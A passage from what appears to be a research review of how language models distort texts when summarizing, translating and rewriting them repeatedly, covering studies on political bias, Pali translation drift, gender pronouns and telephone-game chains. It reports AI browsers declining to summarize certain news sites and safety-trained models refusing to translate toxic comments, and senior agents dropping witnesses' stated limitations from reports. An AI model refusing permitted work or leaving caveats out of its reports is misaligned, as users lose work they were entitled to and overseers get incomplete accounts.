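Omission can also happen before a model writes anything. Xia and colleagues had to drop the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge from their audit because the browsers consistently declined to summarize them. Comparing summaries of different outlets can't detect this kind of omission.

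### Several articles about one event

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open-weight models write combined summaries of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier then labelled the political leaning of each sentence in the summaries. The summaries underrepresented centrist content and overrepresented partisan content.

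This seems to contradict the browser audit, possibly because the tasks differ. A browser had to summarize one article and could only change how it presented that article's views. With several articles, a model also chooses which ones to draw on. It could take most of its material from partisan articles, which may contain the most distinctive claims, and still describe those claims calmly. The measurements may also explain the contradiction. Huang and colleagues used publishers' ratings for the source articles, so a plain report of a vote counted as left-leaning if a left-leaning outlet published it. Their classifier was trained on labelled articles, and single sentences give it much less information.

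The two studies of multiple sources also reached different results on order. Huang and colleagues changed which articles came first and found no significant effect on quality or fairness. Their groups of articles had fewer than 5,000 words in total, while the parliamentary debates averaged 25 speeches and were probably longer, so models may neglect the middle only when the input is long. The studies also measured different things. Huang and colleagues compared whole summaries and did not score how well each article was represented, so they could have missed a tendency to neglect the articles in the middle.

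### Company filings

Summaries can also distort research when economists use them as data. Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal study this in *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, a working paper revised in July 2026. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* (2026), they had four models summarize the risk disclosures and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. They examined omissions, "injections" (material the model added), and how the rate of each affects the summaries.

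These rates matter most when they differ between companies or years. Suppose a model omits one risk in ten from short filings and four in ten from long ones. If every company's filings grow longer over 20 years while the number of risks stays the same, the summaries will make risk appear to fall. More generally, Ludwig and colleagues point out that the bias in a statistical result depends on how a model's errors vary across the texts. Errors that vary with something the economist is studying can create a false relationship or hide a real one.

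Two related studies of data extraction from company filings show how hard omissions are to notice. The models looked for one particular fact, a financial threshold that a company's lenders require it to meet. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports a check of 220 filings for which all four models had recorded no threshold. Language models that read the full filings found a threshold in 16 of them. All 16 omissions came from a rule that the researcher had built into the procedure for all four models, so the models may not have been at fault. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) calculates that a researcher who checked only the filings on which the models disagreed would accept about 89% of the results without checking them, including all 16 omissions.

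### Whether instructions help

Telling a model to be fair has worked no better than telling it to be accurate. In the parliamentary study, telling models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order in any model. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts meant to reduce political bias. The results varied by model and measure, but in all three model families the summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organizations in the articles.

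Changing the procedure worked better. The parliamentary researchers had the models summarize each speech separately, combine the results by theme, and then write the final summary. For Claude Sonnet 4, their results imply that the gap between the first speaker and the worst-represented one shrank from about 0.30 to 0.13, partly because the first speakers' score fell from 0.46 to 0.38. The method did not remove the differences between parties or languages.

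The evidence conflicts on whether a lower temperature reduces distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized claim were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found the opposite for distortions of certainty. The two studies used different models and looked at different kinds of change. A low temperature helps only if the model's most likely wording is faithful to the source.

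## Distortions found in translations

Human translators, like models, change texts in regular ways, even though a translation should keep everything in its source. Any change of meaning can look like a mistake, so an auditor who ignores how humans translate will blame models for changes that people also make.

### The habits of human translators

Scholars have long suspected that translators make implicit meaning explicit. For example, "The factory closed. Unemployment rose" may become "Unemployment rose because the factory closed", which presents a sequence of events as cause and effect. Translators supposedly also use plainer, less varied vocabulary and replace unusual phrases with conventional ones, such as "before the Lord" in the Greek Pentateuch.

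The evidence for these habits is uneven. In 2013 Volansky, Ordan and Wintner trained classifiers to tell translated English from original English, testing one suggested trait at a time. Linking words such as "therefore", a sign of explicitness, separated the two fairly well. Measures of simplicity gave mixed results, and most measures of conventional wording did little better than guessing. The original English texts were not the sources of the translations, so the study can't show how translators changed any particular claim.

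Researchers call the traits that distinguish translations from original writing translationese, and *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (2022) adapts a bias-removal technique to remove them from embeddings. Some of the displacement an auditor sees in an embedding space may therefore occur simply because a text is a translation. Machines can also exaggerate human translators' tendency to use less varied language. *Machine Translationese* (2021) found that the translation systems of the time lost variety in vocabulary and word forms.

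Comparing a model's translations with human ones separates the shared habit from the exaggeration.

### The Pali audit

An auditor can sometimes use existing translations as a baseline. For *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) selected 1,700 passages from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, that three established translators, Bhikkhu Sujato, Thanissaro Bhikkhu and Bhikkhu Bodhi, had all translated into English. Four models (Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then translated each passage, producing 6,800 translations.

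The researchers treated the three human translations as a range of acceptable renderings and measured how far outside it each model's translation fell. Let $e(c)$ be the embedding of the model's translation, $e(r_j)$ the embedding of human translation *j*, and $\bar r$ the average of the three human embeddings. Normalized drift is

$$\text{drift}=\frac{\lVert e(c)-\bar r\rVert}{\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert e(r_j)-\bar r\rVert}$$

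Suppose the human translations are at (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (0, −8) in two dimensions. Their average is (0, 0), and their distances from it are 5, 5 and 8, with a mean of 6. A model's translation at (9, 12) is 15 from the average, so its drift is 15/6, or 2.5.

A drift of 1 means that the model's translation is as far from the centre as the human translations are on average. This is a strict standard, because the centre was calculated from the human translations themselves. If a fourth human translation differed from the other three by as much as they differ from one another, its drift would be √2, or about 1.41. The models' averages were lower, from 1.11 for GPT-5.5 to 1.39 for Grok. The models may have been trained on these translations, which are all online, or they may tend towards average wording. Scoring each human translator against the other two, and the models against the same pairs,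 would give a fairer comparison.

Language models seem able to translate a text well without having seen a published translation of it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), specialists graded 60 machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Half were from a work with two published English translations, and half were from a book of drug recipes that had never been translated into English. The translations from the first work averaged 95.2 out of 100, and those from the recipe book averaged 79.9. But two recipe passages crowded with rare technical terms accounted for most of the gap, and the other recipe passages scored within four points of the previously translated work.

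### Judging the outliers

To check whether unusual translations were wrong, Metzger and colleagues sent all 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 to three judge models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview). They gave the judges the Pali, the human translations and the model's translation, but not the model's name. The judges marked an error as major if it would materially mislead a reader, and as minor if it needed correcting but left the main meaning recoverable. By majority vote, 865 translations were valid, 169 had a minor error and 169 had a major one.

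The published counts also make it possible to separate Grok from the other three models, as in the last two columns here:

| Drift | Translations | Valid | Minor error | Major error | Major error, Grok | Major error, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 22.7% | 9.0% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% | 74.4% | 7.1% |

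The share of translations with major errors rises from 7.9% to 51.6% as drift increases, but almost all of the final jump comes from Grok. The other models had only 42 translations with drift above 3.0, and three of those contained a major error. For these models, there is little sign that translations with extreme drift are more likely to contain major errors than those with moderate drift.

Two of the paper's examples show that a wrong translation can have less drift than a valid one. In one verse, the daughters of Māra, the Buddha's tempter, promise to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. A model's translation, with a drift of 2.48, had them tell their father "we will bind you with the snare of lust", which makes Māra the captive. In another verse, a monk explains why he lives on alms instead of enjoying himself first. The model's compact translation had a drift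 of 4.67, but the judges and the human adjudicator all considered it valid.

One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations to check the panel of judges. The panel rated ten of the 15 major errors as major and the other five as minor. It also rated five minor errors as major and accepted 36 of the 58 translations with minor errors as valid. No independent expert checked the researcher's labels.

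This sample also included 200 translations below the threshold of 1.5, three of which had major errors. The rate was 1% for drift below 1 and 2% for drift between 1 and 1.5. At those rates, the 5,597 translations that did not exceed the threshold would contain roughly 56 to 112 major errors, in addition to the 169 above it. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three cases, but a sizeable minority of the major errors may not have raised embedding drift above the threshold.

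### What went wrong

| Type of major error | All models | Grok 4.3 | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission or truncation | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong doctrinal term | 35 | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong person acting or acted on | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Addition or invention | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Negation or polarity | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Abbreviated repetition left unresolved | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Other | 11 | 3 | 8 |

Omission was the most common type of error overall because of Grok. The other three models more often chose a misleading doctrinal term or confused who did what to whom. Of the 150 passages with a major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation and none had one in all four. But the judges had not seen 322 of the 600 translations of these passages, so more of the passages may have major errors in several translations.

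Large omissions can depend on a document's length and format as well as its meaning. Source Library, an online collection of old books, estimates that about 0.59% of its 4.25 million machine-translated pages are missing nearly all their text. According to its account, which an AI agent drafted, the affected pages were typically about six times as long as unaffected ones. Tibetan pages fared especially badly, but in a sample of these, 87% had garbled text from the scanning software, so the translation model had no usable text. In Latin, where the scanned text was clean, the stronger of two Gemini models lost 0.035% of pages and an older, cheaper one lost 0.378%.

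### Distance without direction

Normalized drift cannot show whether a model favours a particular meaning. In the numerical example, a translation at (−9, −12) has the same drift as the one at (9, 12), although it lies on the opposite side of the human translations. A translation that makes the Buddha sound harsher could get the same score as one that makes him sound gentler. The error types don't record direction either, since a doctrinal term can be wrong by being too vague or too specific.

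Coding the direction would require looking at more than the errors. Bodhi usually translates *dukkha*, a central Buddhist term, as "suffering", while Thanissaro prefers "stress". If a model chose the milder word every time, a judge could call each instance a valid variation because a respected translator's usage supports it, but readers would still get a milder Buddhism than Bodhi's. An auditor would therefore need to code a sample of the valid and low-drift translations, then compare how often the model and each human translator chose the milder option.

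The 18 polarity errors are easier to code. If 14 of them turned a denial into an affirmation, the sign test would give a *p* of 0.03. But a translator can drop "not" only from a sentence that contains it, so the auditor should compare how often negative sentences lost their negation with how often positive sentences gained one.

### Political speeches in 21 languages

In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested whether models translate speeches from some parties better than others. They assembled European Parliament speeches available in 21 languages and labeled with the speaker's party. Five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions. The official translations served as references.

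The researchers used COMET and BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with its reference. COMET scores are not comparable across language pairs, so the researchers combined rankings with the Borda count. Within each language pair, the eight party groups are ranked by average score and receive from seven points for the best down to zero for the worst. A group's final score is its average number of points over the 420 pairs. If party made no difference, every group would average about 3.5.

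| Group, roughly from left to right | Borda score, Llama 3.1 70B (COMET) | Borda score, Qwen3 8B (COMET) | BLEU into English, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left (NGL) | 0.34 | 0.80 | 39.8 |
| Social democrats (S&D) | 5.47 | 5.82 | 41.6 |
| Greens (EFA) | 1.06 | 1.47 | 39.9 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 5.16 | 4.82 | 41.1 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 5.81 | 6.64 | 41.3 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 4.32 | 3.41 | 40.1 |
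| Eurosceptics (EFD) | 3.44 | 4.02 | 41.5 |
| Non-attached members | 2.40 | 1.03 | 39.8 |

In all five models, the large groups of the left and right did well, as did the liberals, while the radical left and the non-attached members did badly. The Greens' position depended on the metric. For Llama 3.1 70B, their Borda score was 1.06 with COMET but 3.81 with BLEU, slightly above the neutral value.

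Ranks don't show how large a difference is, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge. The last column shows that the best and worst groups differed by less than two points on BLEU's 100-point scale. The 420 language pairs also contain the same speeches, so 420 similar rankings are much weaker evidence than 420 independent ones. For example, if the radical left's speeches in 2011 happened to include more idioms, that alone could put the group last in many pairs.

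The researchers tried to rule out some other explanations. When they controlled for topic, using the parliamentary committee as a proxy, party still had a significant effect in 411 of the 420 pairs for Llama 3.1 70B with COMET. Party also mattered after they controlled for the language of the speech. Neither check accounts for differences in style, such as sarcasm or long sentences. The official translations could also contribute to the effect. Some may have been made through a third language, and a model loses points for departing from them even when its translation is correct.

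In a 2026 follow-up, *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, Lerner and Yvon looked for the source of the gap. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Groups whose official translations had high perplexity tended to have low COMET rankings, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.95 across the five pretrained models. This relationship is partly built into the measure, since a model rarely produces a translation to which it assigns low probability. The relationship was weaker but remained when the models were given the translations without the original speeches. The same groups' texts also had high perplexity both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mostly from pretraining, although each correlation is based on only eight groups.

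### Poor quality and political change

Translations of the radical left can score lower without changing its politics. Suppose a member says "The bailout robbed workers." One model writes "The bailout stole the workers", a clumsy error with no obvious political direction. Another writes "The bailout affected workers", which reads well but removes the accusation. A quality metric might even prefer the second translation.

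To detect that kind of change, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, compare the stance of each source with the stance of its translation. One of their two statistical tests is McNemar's, which uses only the texts that switched sides. If *b* texts went from favourable to unfavourable and *c* went the other way, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose a model translates 500 opinion pieces, of which 260 are favourable, and that 40 become unfavourable while 20 switch the other way. McNemar's statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20), or about 6.7, and *p* is about 0.01. The two-proportion Z-test compares the overall shares, here 52% favourable before translation and 48% after. It gives a *p* of about 0.21 because it doesn't pair each translation with its source. Neither test would detect a change if 30 texts switched each way, so an auditor should also report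 how many stances changed in total.

Shafiabadi and Yvon first checked that the tests responded to translations they had deliberately distorted by varying amounts. None of the twelve multilingual models they then evaluated reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested. This standard is demanding because a model with no tendency to distort stance can still fail one of many tests by chance. Repeated failures in the same direction would be more worrying than a single failure.

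Comparing the translations of opposite statements can reveal reversals without a stance classifier or a reference translation. *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically* (2026) gave three specialized translation models pairs of such statements. If "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" receive the same translation into Hausa, at least one translation must be wrong. Someone who reads Hausa still has to determine which, and the test misses a reversal if the two translations are worded differently.

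### Softer or harsher wording

*Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) compared three translation models on five languages and found some statistical shifts in sentiment but no consistent bias. Newer models may have different problems because they encode more knowledge of the cultures they translate between. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) found that using this knowledge can make a text's label, such as its sentiment, more likely to change.

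Some political terms have no neutral equivalent. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (2026) examined how three models handled words such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria" in Hebrew and English. According to the summary in *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026), translations into English leaned left and translations into Hebrew leaned right, though not in every model. A model could produce this pattern without favouring either side. Israeli officials say "Judea and Samaria" for the territory that most English-language media call the West Bank, so using each language's customary name shifts the text left in English and right in Hebrew. Human translators face the same choice, and it is hard to tell how much of the lean comes from the models without human translations of the same texts for comparison.

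Comparing tone across languages also requires a scorer that treats the languages alike. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on translation systems for 1,600 languages, uses a simple correction. If *z* is a classifier's toxicity score for a text and μ is its average score for harmless sentences in that language, the added toxicity is

$$\Delta=(z_{\text{version}}-\mu_{\text{target language}})-(z_{\text{source}}-\mu_{\text{source language}})$$

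Subtracting the averages keeps translations from looking harsher merely because the classifier always rates their language as harsher. In a test covering 207 languages, fewer than 1.5% of translations were flagged for any system. But the test sentences were not toxic to begin with, so the result shows only that the systems seldom add abuse, not whether they tone down existing abuse.

Refusals can also make a set of translations milder than the original texts. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, and that a model fine-tuned for translation refused less often than Llama 3 in every language tested. If a researcher translates 1,000 online comments and the model refuses the 50 most abusive, the remaining 950 will make the discussion look calmer than it was, even if every translation is perfect.

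### When the language forces a choice of gender

The Hungarian sentence *ő egy orvos* can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because *ő*, like Finnish *hän*, covers both. If 55% of doctors are men and a model always writes the likelier pronoun, each choice is a sensible guess, but the translations exaggerate the share of men from 55% to 100%.

*How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020) tested Google Translate with Hungarian sentences about occupations. It compared the English pronouns with employment statistics and with a survey of whether Hungarians thought of each job as male or female. The pronouns matched the survey more closely than the statistics. Errors occurred against both sexes but were much more common against women.

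The WinoMT benchmark (2019) covers a different problem, in which the source does indicate a person's gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", "her" identifies the doctor as a woman, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine *doctora*. Systems at the time often used the masculine form. That is an ordinary translation error, whereas translating the Hungarian *ő* ("he" or "she") as "he" becomes a distortion only when the same choice recurs across many sentences.

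A model can improve on one problem without improving on the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) argues that a good model should be confident when the source reveals someone's gender and uncertain when it doesn't. One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives "he" 95% has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The study found that models that accurately translated sentences with a clear gender were not necessarily uncertain about the ambiguous ones. Attempts to remove bias also affected the two kinds of sentence independently, so an auditor should report results for them separately.

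Other recent results are harder to interpret. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* cites research showing that language models often default to masculine forms and have more gender bias than older translation systems, though better prompts reduced it by up to 12%. Its own tests flagged 265 cases of gender bias, but neither this count nor its count of cultural bias separates insertions from removals. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) found that Google's translation changed the direction of gender associations and weakened them. It measured how close words were to "he" and "she" in an embedding space, which is only indirect evidence of how a translation describes any particular person.

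### Choosing the target language

A model can also make a political judgment before it translates anything. Gorovaia and colleagues asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language, so the models had to guess which one was meant. They wrote the requests in 17 languages and collected 15,680 responses.

Russian was the most common choice apart from English. Requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani led to Russian in every model, and requests in Hebrew led to Arabic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 asked for clarification most often, while the Chinese models and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite chose from a wider range of languages. The wording of the request affected the choice, but the researchers did not run significance tests. They warn that a choice may reflect patterns in the training data rather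 than a political position. They also did not check whether the recipes changed, so the experiment provides evidence of how models handle an incomplete instruction but does not measure how faithfully they translate.

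## What happens when texts are rewritten repeatedly

One model may summarize a news article, a second may translate the summary, and a third may turn the translation into a briefing. Each model works only from the text it receives, so it keeps the changes earlier models made and adds its own. A tendency that hardly matters in a single summary can therefore build up over several rewrites.

### How small changes build up

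Suppose that every text is either negative or neutral, and that each pass through a model turns 34.8% of the negative texts neutral and 8.8% of the neutral texts negative. These rates are the averages that Xia and colleagues measured when browsers summarized news articles once. If $x_t$ is the share of negative texts after *t* passes, then

$$x_{t+1}=(1-0.348)\,x_t+0.088\,(1-x_t)=0.088+0.564\,x_t$$

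| Passes | Negative share, if all start negative | Negative share, if all start neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 65% | 9% |
| 2 | 46% | 14% |
| 3 | 35% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

The share stops changing when as many texts turn negative as turn neutral. Setting $x_{t+1}$ equal to $x_t$ gives

$$x^*=\frac{0.088}{0.348+0.088}\approx 0.20$$

After ten passes, nobody could tell from the share of negative texts which set had started out negative.

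The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both were a tenth as large, 90% of the negative texts would still be negative after three passes, and an auditor might see little to worry about. But the share would fall to 29% after 50 passes and keep falling toward 20%.

All of this assumes that the rates stay constant from one pass to the next. They may not, because summarizing a summary is a different task from summarizing an article, and because some texts lose their tone more easily than others. Suppose that 34.8% of the negative articles are negative only because of a few angry adjectives, which any summary drops, and that the rest describe disasters. The first pass would turn 34.8% of them neutral, as before, but later passes would have no further effect. At least 65% would still be negative after three passes, instead of 35%.

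Omissions build up differently because they are hard to reverse. A model can make a neutral text negative again, but it can only guess at a qualification that is missing from its input. The return rate is therefore close to zero, and almost all qualifications are eventually lost. If each pass drops 5% of the remaining qualifications, 60% of the original ones are left after ten passes and 8% after 50.

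### People retelling stories

Psychologists have studied chains like these since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett introduced the method. One person reads a story and retells it, the next works only from that retelling, and so on, as in the game of telephone. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reports that, in research on human communication, retellings become simpler and more alike and express less uncertainty, while emotional material spreads more readily.

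One explanation is that people fill gaps in what they remember with what they expect. Suppose a story mentions a fish 90 cm long, everyone in the chain expects fish to be about 30 cm long, and each person retells the length as a weighted average of what they heard (80%) and what they expected (20%). The fish is 78 cm long after one retelling and 36 cm after ten. A fish that started at 10 cm would be 28 cm after ten, so by then the length depends much more on what the retellers expect than on the original story.

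Theories of iterated learning, such as the one Griffiths and Kalish proposed in 2007, describe this as convergence toward the retellers' prior beliefs. An auditor might therefore be able to infer a model's priors from the end of a long chain, whatever text it started from.

### Attractors in chains of models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models. They gave six models 20 texts written by people and set three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 passes for each text and task. After each pass, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty (the years of schooling a reader would need).

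They looked for attractors, values toward which texts move from different starting points. To find them, they fitted a straight line that predicts the score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

$$\text{final}=I+s\times\text{initial}\qquad\quad\text{position}=\frac{I}{1-s}\qquad\quad\text{strength}=1-s$$

This is the line used to measure flattening, fitted to a whole chain instead of a single pass. If *I* is 2 and *s* is 0.6, the attractor is at 5 with a strength of 0.4. A text that starts at 9 should end at 7.4, and one that starts at 1 should end at 2.6.

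Attractors were weaker when the task gave the model less freedom. Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing it the weakest, and an extra experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed gave the same result. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other attributes and quickly fell to almost zero, while positivity changed little when the models were only rephrasing. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than three of the other models.

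Some attractors differed between models. Chains of GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while chains of GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Results from a single pass could also be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than those of Llama 3 8B, but after nine passes Llama's were much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and attribute. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any slope between −1 and 1 counts as an attractor, and random errors in the initial scores alone can pull a slope below 1. The differences in attractor strength between tasks are more convincing. Rephrasing is the only one of the three tasks that requires a model to preserve the source's meaning, so it is the most relevant to translations and summaries.

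Ghafouri and Ferrara ran longer chains on a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. In one experiment, they wrote ten short texts that stated the same facts about artificial sweeteners with different levels of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Each text went through 100 chains of 100 passes. The texts initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, but by the end all of them had converged to an average of around 4.4. The gap between the five least assertive texts and the five most assertive shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25.

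Much of this may have come from the instruction for each model to share "the important parts" of the text with the next one, which encourages cutting. Deleting "perhaps" from a cautious text and "undeniably" from an assertive one would leave two plain statements of similar certainty, even if the model had no preference for moderate confidence.

Their experiment with a 195-word news article also suggests that cutting was important. After 100 passes the article was down to about 50 words, and on average only 8.8 of 26 chosen details survived. The hedges disappeared almost at once, but percentages, quotations and durations disappeared nearly as fast, and only two of the 26 details were hedges. It therefore isn't clear that the model removed hedges more readily than other details.

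Repeated rewriting showed little sign of political bias. When a text contained several arguments about housing or a controversial speaker, arguments for and against survived about equally well, but persuasive arguments survived better than weaker ones. Weak arguments generally survived better when each was the only argument in its text. Much of the loss therefore came from having to share limited space with other arguments.

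### Repeated translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025), two small models translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips, it was about a bus that was fined. After 100, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock.

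Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each version for factuality, based on how much of its content the original supported. The table shows how steeply this score fell for news articles. More negative numbers mean a faster decline.

| Other language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
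| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These average slopes are useful only for comparison. The loss per round trip can't be constant, because a score between 0 and 1 can't fall by 0.018 a hundred times.

French, German and Dutch resemble English and share its alphabet, but the alphabet doesn't explain the whole pattern. Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet, yet Mistral lost facts faster when translating through Vietnamese than through Chinese in all three collections of texts. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text in each language matters, which would fit these results.

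Longer translation routes did more damage. When two models took turns translating through French and Thai and back to English, factuality fell to 0.063 after ten rounds. With Chinese and German added, it fell to 0.054. However, each round on the longer route involves five translations instead of three, so the extra languages may have mattered only because they added steps. Both routes reached 0.04 after 100 rounds, so almost all the damage had occurred in the first ten.

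Tighter instructions preserved more of the original, as they had for Perez and colleagues, and so did a lower temperature. At a temperature near zero, factuality slipped in the first two round trips and then held steady, probably because the model had reached a wording it could translate into French and back with hardly any changes. At a temperature of 1, factuality kept falling. These tests of instructions and temperature covered only 30 articles and one model.

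Comparing a text only with its round-trip translation can miss distortions that cancel out. If a model makes an angry letter politer in French and then restores the anger in English, a French reader would still have received the polite letter. An auditor therefore has to score the intermediate translations too.

### Long editing jobs

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested 19 models on editing work in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in a new session. A perfect model would recover the original. Each model did ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares content instead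 of wording, so 200 g of butter matches 0.2 kg but not 800 g.

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. In this table, the third column shows how much content would have remained if every round trip had kept the same share as the first. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip caused a loss of ten points or more.

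| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Expected after 20 at a constant rate | Actual score after 20 | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 72% |

Assuming a constant rate overestimates the damage for all five models, so the two-state example may also exaggerate what happens in long chains. The rates also changed by different amounts, and GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 went from almost level after two interactions to 16 points apart after 20.

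Most round trips did little harm, but a few lowered a document's score by 10 to 30 points or more. These severe errors account for about 80% of the total loss, though half of Claude 4.6 Opus's runs had none. Average scores still decline smoothly because the severe errors happen at different times in different runs.

A directional tendency such as softening would instead produce small shifts in the same direction in most runs. Two chains can lose the same amount on average for these different reasons, so an auditor should look at individual runs and report the median as well as the mean. Even a large loss on DELEGATE-52 doesn't show a directional tendency, because the score doesn't measure the direction of changes.

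In a follow-up post in May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft described the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. They also pointed out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialized tools. However, the four models they had tested with their own basic set of tools lost about six points more with the tools than without them.

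Later models probably do better, though no results for them seem to be public. Scores on the benchmark rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, two models released 16 months apart.

### Facts and qualifications in later studies

A strong model can pass on simple facts almost perfectly if that is all it has to do. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs containing 12 facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, through six relays. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, only 61 to 82% did. Zeng concludes that severe decay requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. The relays also didn't correct errors. When Zeng changed a name partway through the small model's chains, the wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100% of them.

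Zeng did not test whether cautious wording survived, and other evidence suggests that it is more easily lost. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) tested eight models in the role of a senior agent, which writes a final answer from other agents' reports. In up to 65% of the claims they cited, the models left out limitations that witnesses had stated. Reminding the models of their duties reduced such failures but didn't eliminate them. The study covered a single step, and in a longer chain the next model could not have known that the limitations existed.

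### How much depends on the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) challenges the use of such chains as simulations of human society. One of the experiments it reproduces is a telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the messages lost their similarity faster. They conclude that the instruction had produced the earlier accuracy. They also found no significant difference between chains without the phrase and chains told to be as inaccurate as possible (*p* = 0.079).

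That second result does not show that a model without the accuracy instruction is as inaccurate as one told to be inaccurate. If the published coefficients are on the same scale, the estimated difference between the neutral and deliberately inaccurate chains was four times the difference between the accurate and neutral ones (0.044 against 0.011), but much less precise. The experiment also measured similarity, so it can't show whether the accuracy instruction reduced a tendency to distort texts in a particular direction. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of scientific summaries, a warning against inaccuracies seemed to make broad claims more common.

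The objection matters most to someone who wants to learn about people. *The PIMMUR Principles* points out that agents in these chains usually just paraphrase a message, whereas people absorb it, combine it with what they already believe and recall it later. An auditor is studying the model itself, which real users do give instructions to, so the auditor should use the wording people use in practice, test several versions of it, and attribute any attractor to the combination of model and instruction.

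### Using a chain as a magnifying test

Suppose a model raises certainty by an average of 0.1 points per pass, which is too little for most readers to notice. If the shift stays constant, it reaches a full point after ten passes. Random changes also accumulate, but more slowly, because some of them cancel. If δ is the average shift per pass, σ the typical size of a random change, and τ the judge's typical error in measuring the difference between two texts, the tendency stands out from the noise after *n* passes by

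$$\frac{n\,\delta}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

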